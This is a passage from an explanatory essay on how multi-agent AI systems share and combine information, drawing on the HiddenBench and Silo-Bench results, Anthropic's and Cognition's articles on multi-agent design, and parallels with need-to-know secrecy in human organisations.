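People did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had all the facts but better when they had to pool them. Discussion closed about half the gap between having some of the facts and having all of them for people, and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models, closed about 60%, though on a different set of tasks. Its agents tended to notice when another agent mentioned something new and to ask for missing facts, while agents using weaker models quickly agreed on the obvious choice.

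Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell at 20. Discussion also helped larger groups less, improving results by 35 percentage points for groups of three and by less than one point for groups of seven. Unlike most people who work under need-to-know, the agents did not know that their information differed. Telling them raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 37%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 47%.

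The researchers then changed how the agents communicated, using 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A separate agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two important facts and a reason to doubt the leading choice, then the group decides | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent must reveal everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

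The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. They failed mainly because they did not mention the facts to each other. The summarizing agent resembles a coordinator who hears only what people choose to mention. It helped one model far more than the other.

The third procedure looks promising for organizations that want to share selectively, but it may be easier to follow in this test than in real life. Each agent in the evacuation task had only one private fact, so sharing one or two facts could reveal everything it had, whereas an intelligence analyst has to choose from thousands.

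HiddenBench also exaggerates how often groups fail, because its designers selected tasks that require sharing information. They generated 200 candidates, kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without all of them, and added eight from other sources. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how many real projects would go wrong.

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each AI agent an equal share of some data and asked the team to calculate something about the whole, such as its largest number or a sorted list. They ran 1,620 experiments with teams of 2 to 100 agents. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Even in teams of two, another model performed 15% to 49% worse than it did alone with all the data.

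Teams of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents succeeded 62% of the time on tasks where one agent could simply collect a result from each of the others. The rate fell to 12% on tasks such as sorting, where any agent might need data from any other, and teams of 50 or more never succeeded at those. The agents exchanged many messages, and Liu and colleagues concluded that they often had enough information but could not combine it correctly. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes partly from answers that were nearly right, which an agent can produce without having received every number.

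The two results are fairly consistent. In Silo-Bench the agents know that the others hold the rest of the data, so they ask for it, but must then do an exact calculation on many pieces. In HiddenBench the reasoning is easy once the facts are shared, but nothing prompts the agents to share them. Investigators found both problems, failing to share information and failing to combine it, in American intelligence. The CIA analyst at the June 2001 meeting did not volunteer what he knew about Mihdhar, and in 2009 analysts who could see all the clues about the Detroit bomber did not connect them.

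Silo-Bench offers another parallel, since its agents usually did worse when they shared data through common files than when they sent messages, even though they exchanged about as much information. A searchable database is useful, but someone still has to recognize what is important in it. The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are probably out of date.

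### Splitting the work or sharing the full context

Two companies published seemingly opposite advice on this problem within a day of each other in June 2025. In *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic described a lead agent that plans how to research a question, gives parts of the work to other agents and combines their findings. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which is easy to split because each company's board can be looked up separately.

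Some of the gain may have come from using more text on each question, as well as from splitting the work. Agents working together used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as much. On a separate test of web research, the amount of text used explained 80% of the variation in performance.

The lead agent also had to explain each task carefully. When Anthropic's early system gave only a short instruction to research a semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each agent needed a clear objective, a description of what to return, advice on sources and tools, and limits that kept it off the others' tasks.

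Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents should normally share the full history of the work, not just messages about it. In its example, agents divide the job of copying the video game Flappy Bird. One might build a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. while another builds a bird in a completely different style. Both have followed their instructions, but they have made conflicting choices that nobody wrote down. Cognition recommended using a single agent that does the steps in order, and summarizing its history if it gets too long.

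The companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also wrote that its method suited tasks whose parts had few connections, and that most programming was a poor fit. Agents can collect facts separately, but agents building parts of the same thing need to know about each other's decisions. In the secret aircraft program, someone could check a list of metal suppliers without an explanation of the engine, but the people fitting the radar beside the engine would need to know its size, heat and vibration.

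### What carries over from people to AI workers

The Oak Ridge staff made a dangerous plan because nobody had told them how neutrons behave in water. An AI worker that lacks a fact can make the same kind of mistake, however capable it is. HiddenBench comes close to testing this, because its shared facts lead toward a mistake that can be recognized only with the missing facts. In both cases, the general remedy is for someone who understands the whole task to decide what each worker needs to know, or for the workers to have a way to find out.

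Feynman's lecture motivated the soldiers and gave them information they could use. There is little reason to expect a similar gain in morale from telling an AI agent the purpose of its work, because an agent does not need to believe in a cause to keep working. Chandler and Kapelner's online workers could stop whenever they got bored, so knowing the purpose could keep them going longer, but a program set to label a thousand images normally labels them all.

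Telling a model the purpose of a task may still change its work. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) reported higher scores when researchers added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to a prompt. A model trained on human writing may have learned that careful answers usually follow such phrases, so the effect need not involve anything like morale. Newer models may not respond the same way.

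Knowing the purpose of a task is more useful to an agent when it helps the agent make a decision. An agent told only to shorten a report may cut a warning that the reader needs, but if it is also told that the reader is a pilot, it has a reason to keep the warning. Like Feynman's operators, an agent benefits more from knowing the purpose if it is free to change how it works.

A company can run a hundred copies of one AI model, but the copies are likely to share blind spots, so a second copy is a weaker check than a second person with different experience. Giving the copies different information makes their views more varied, but leaves each with less information to work from.
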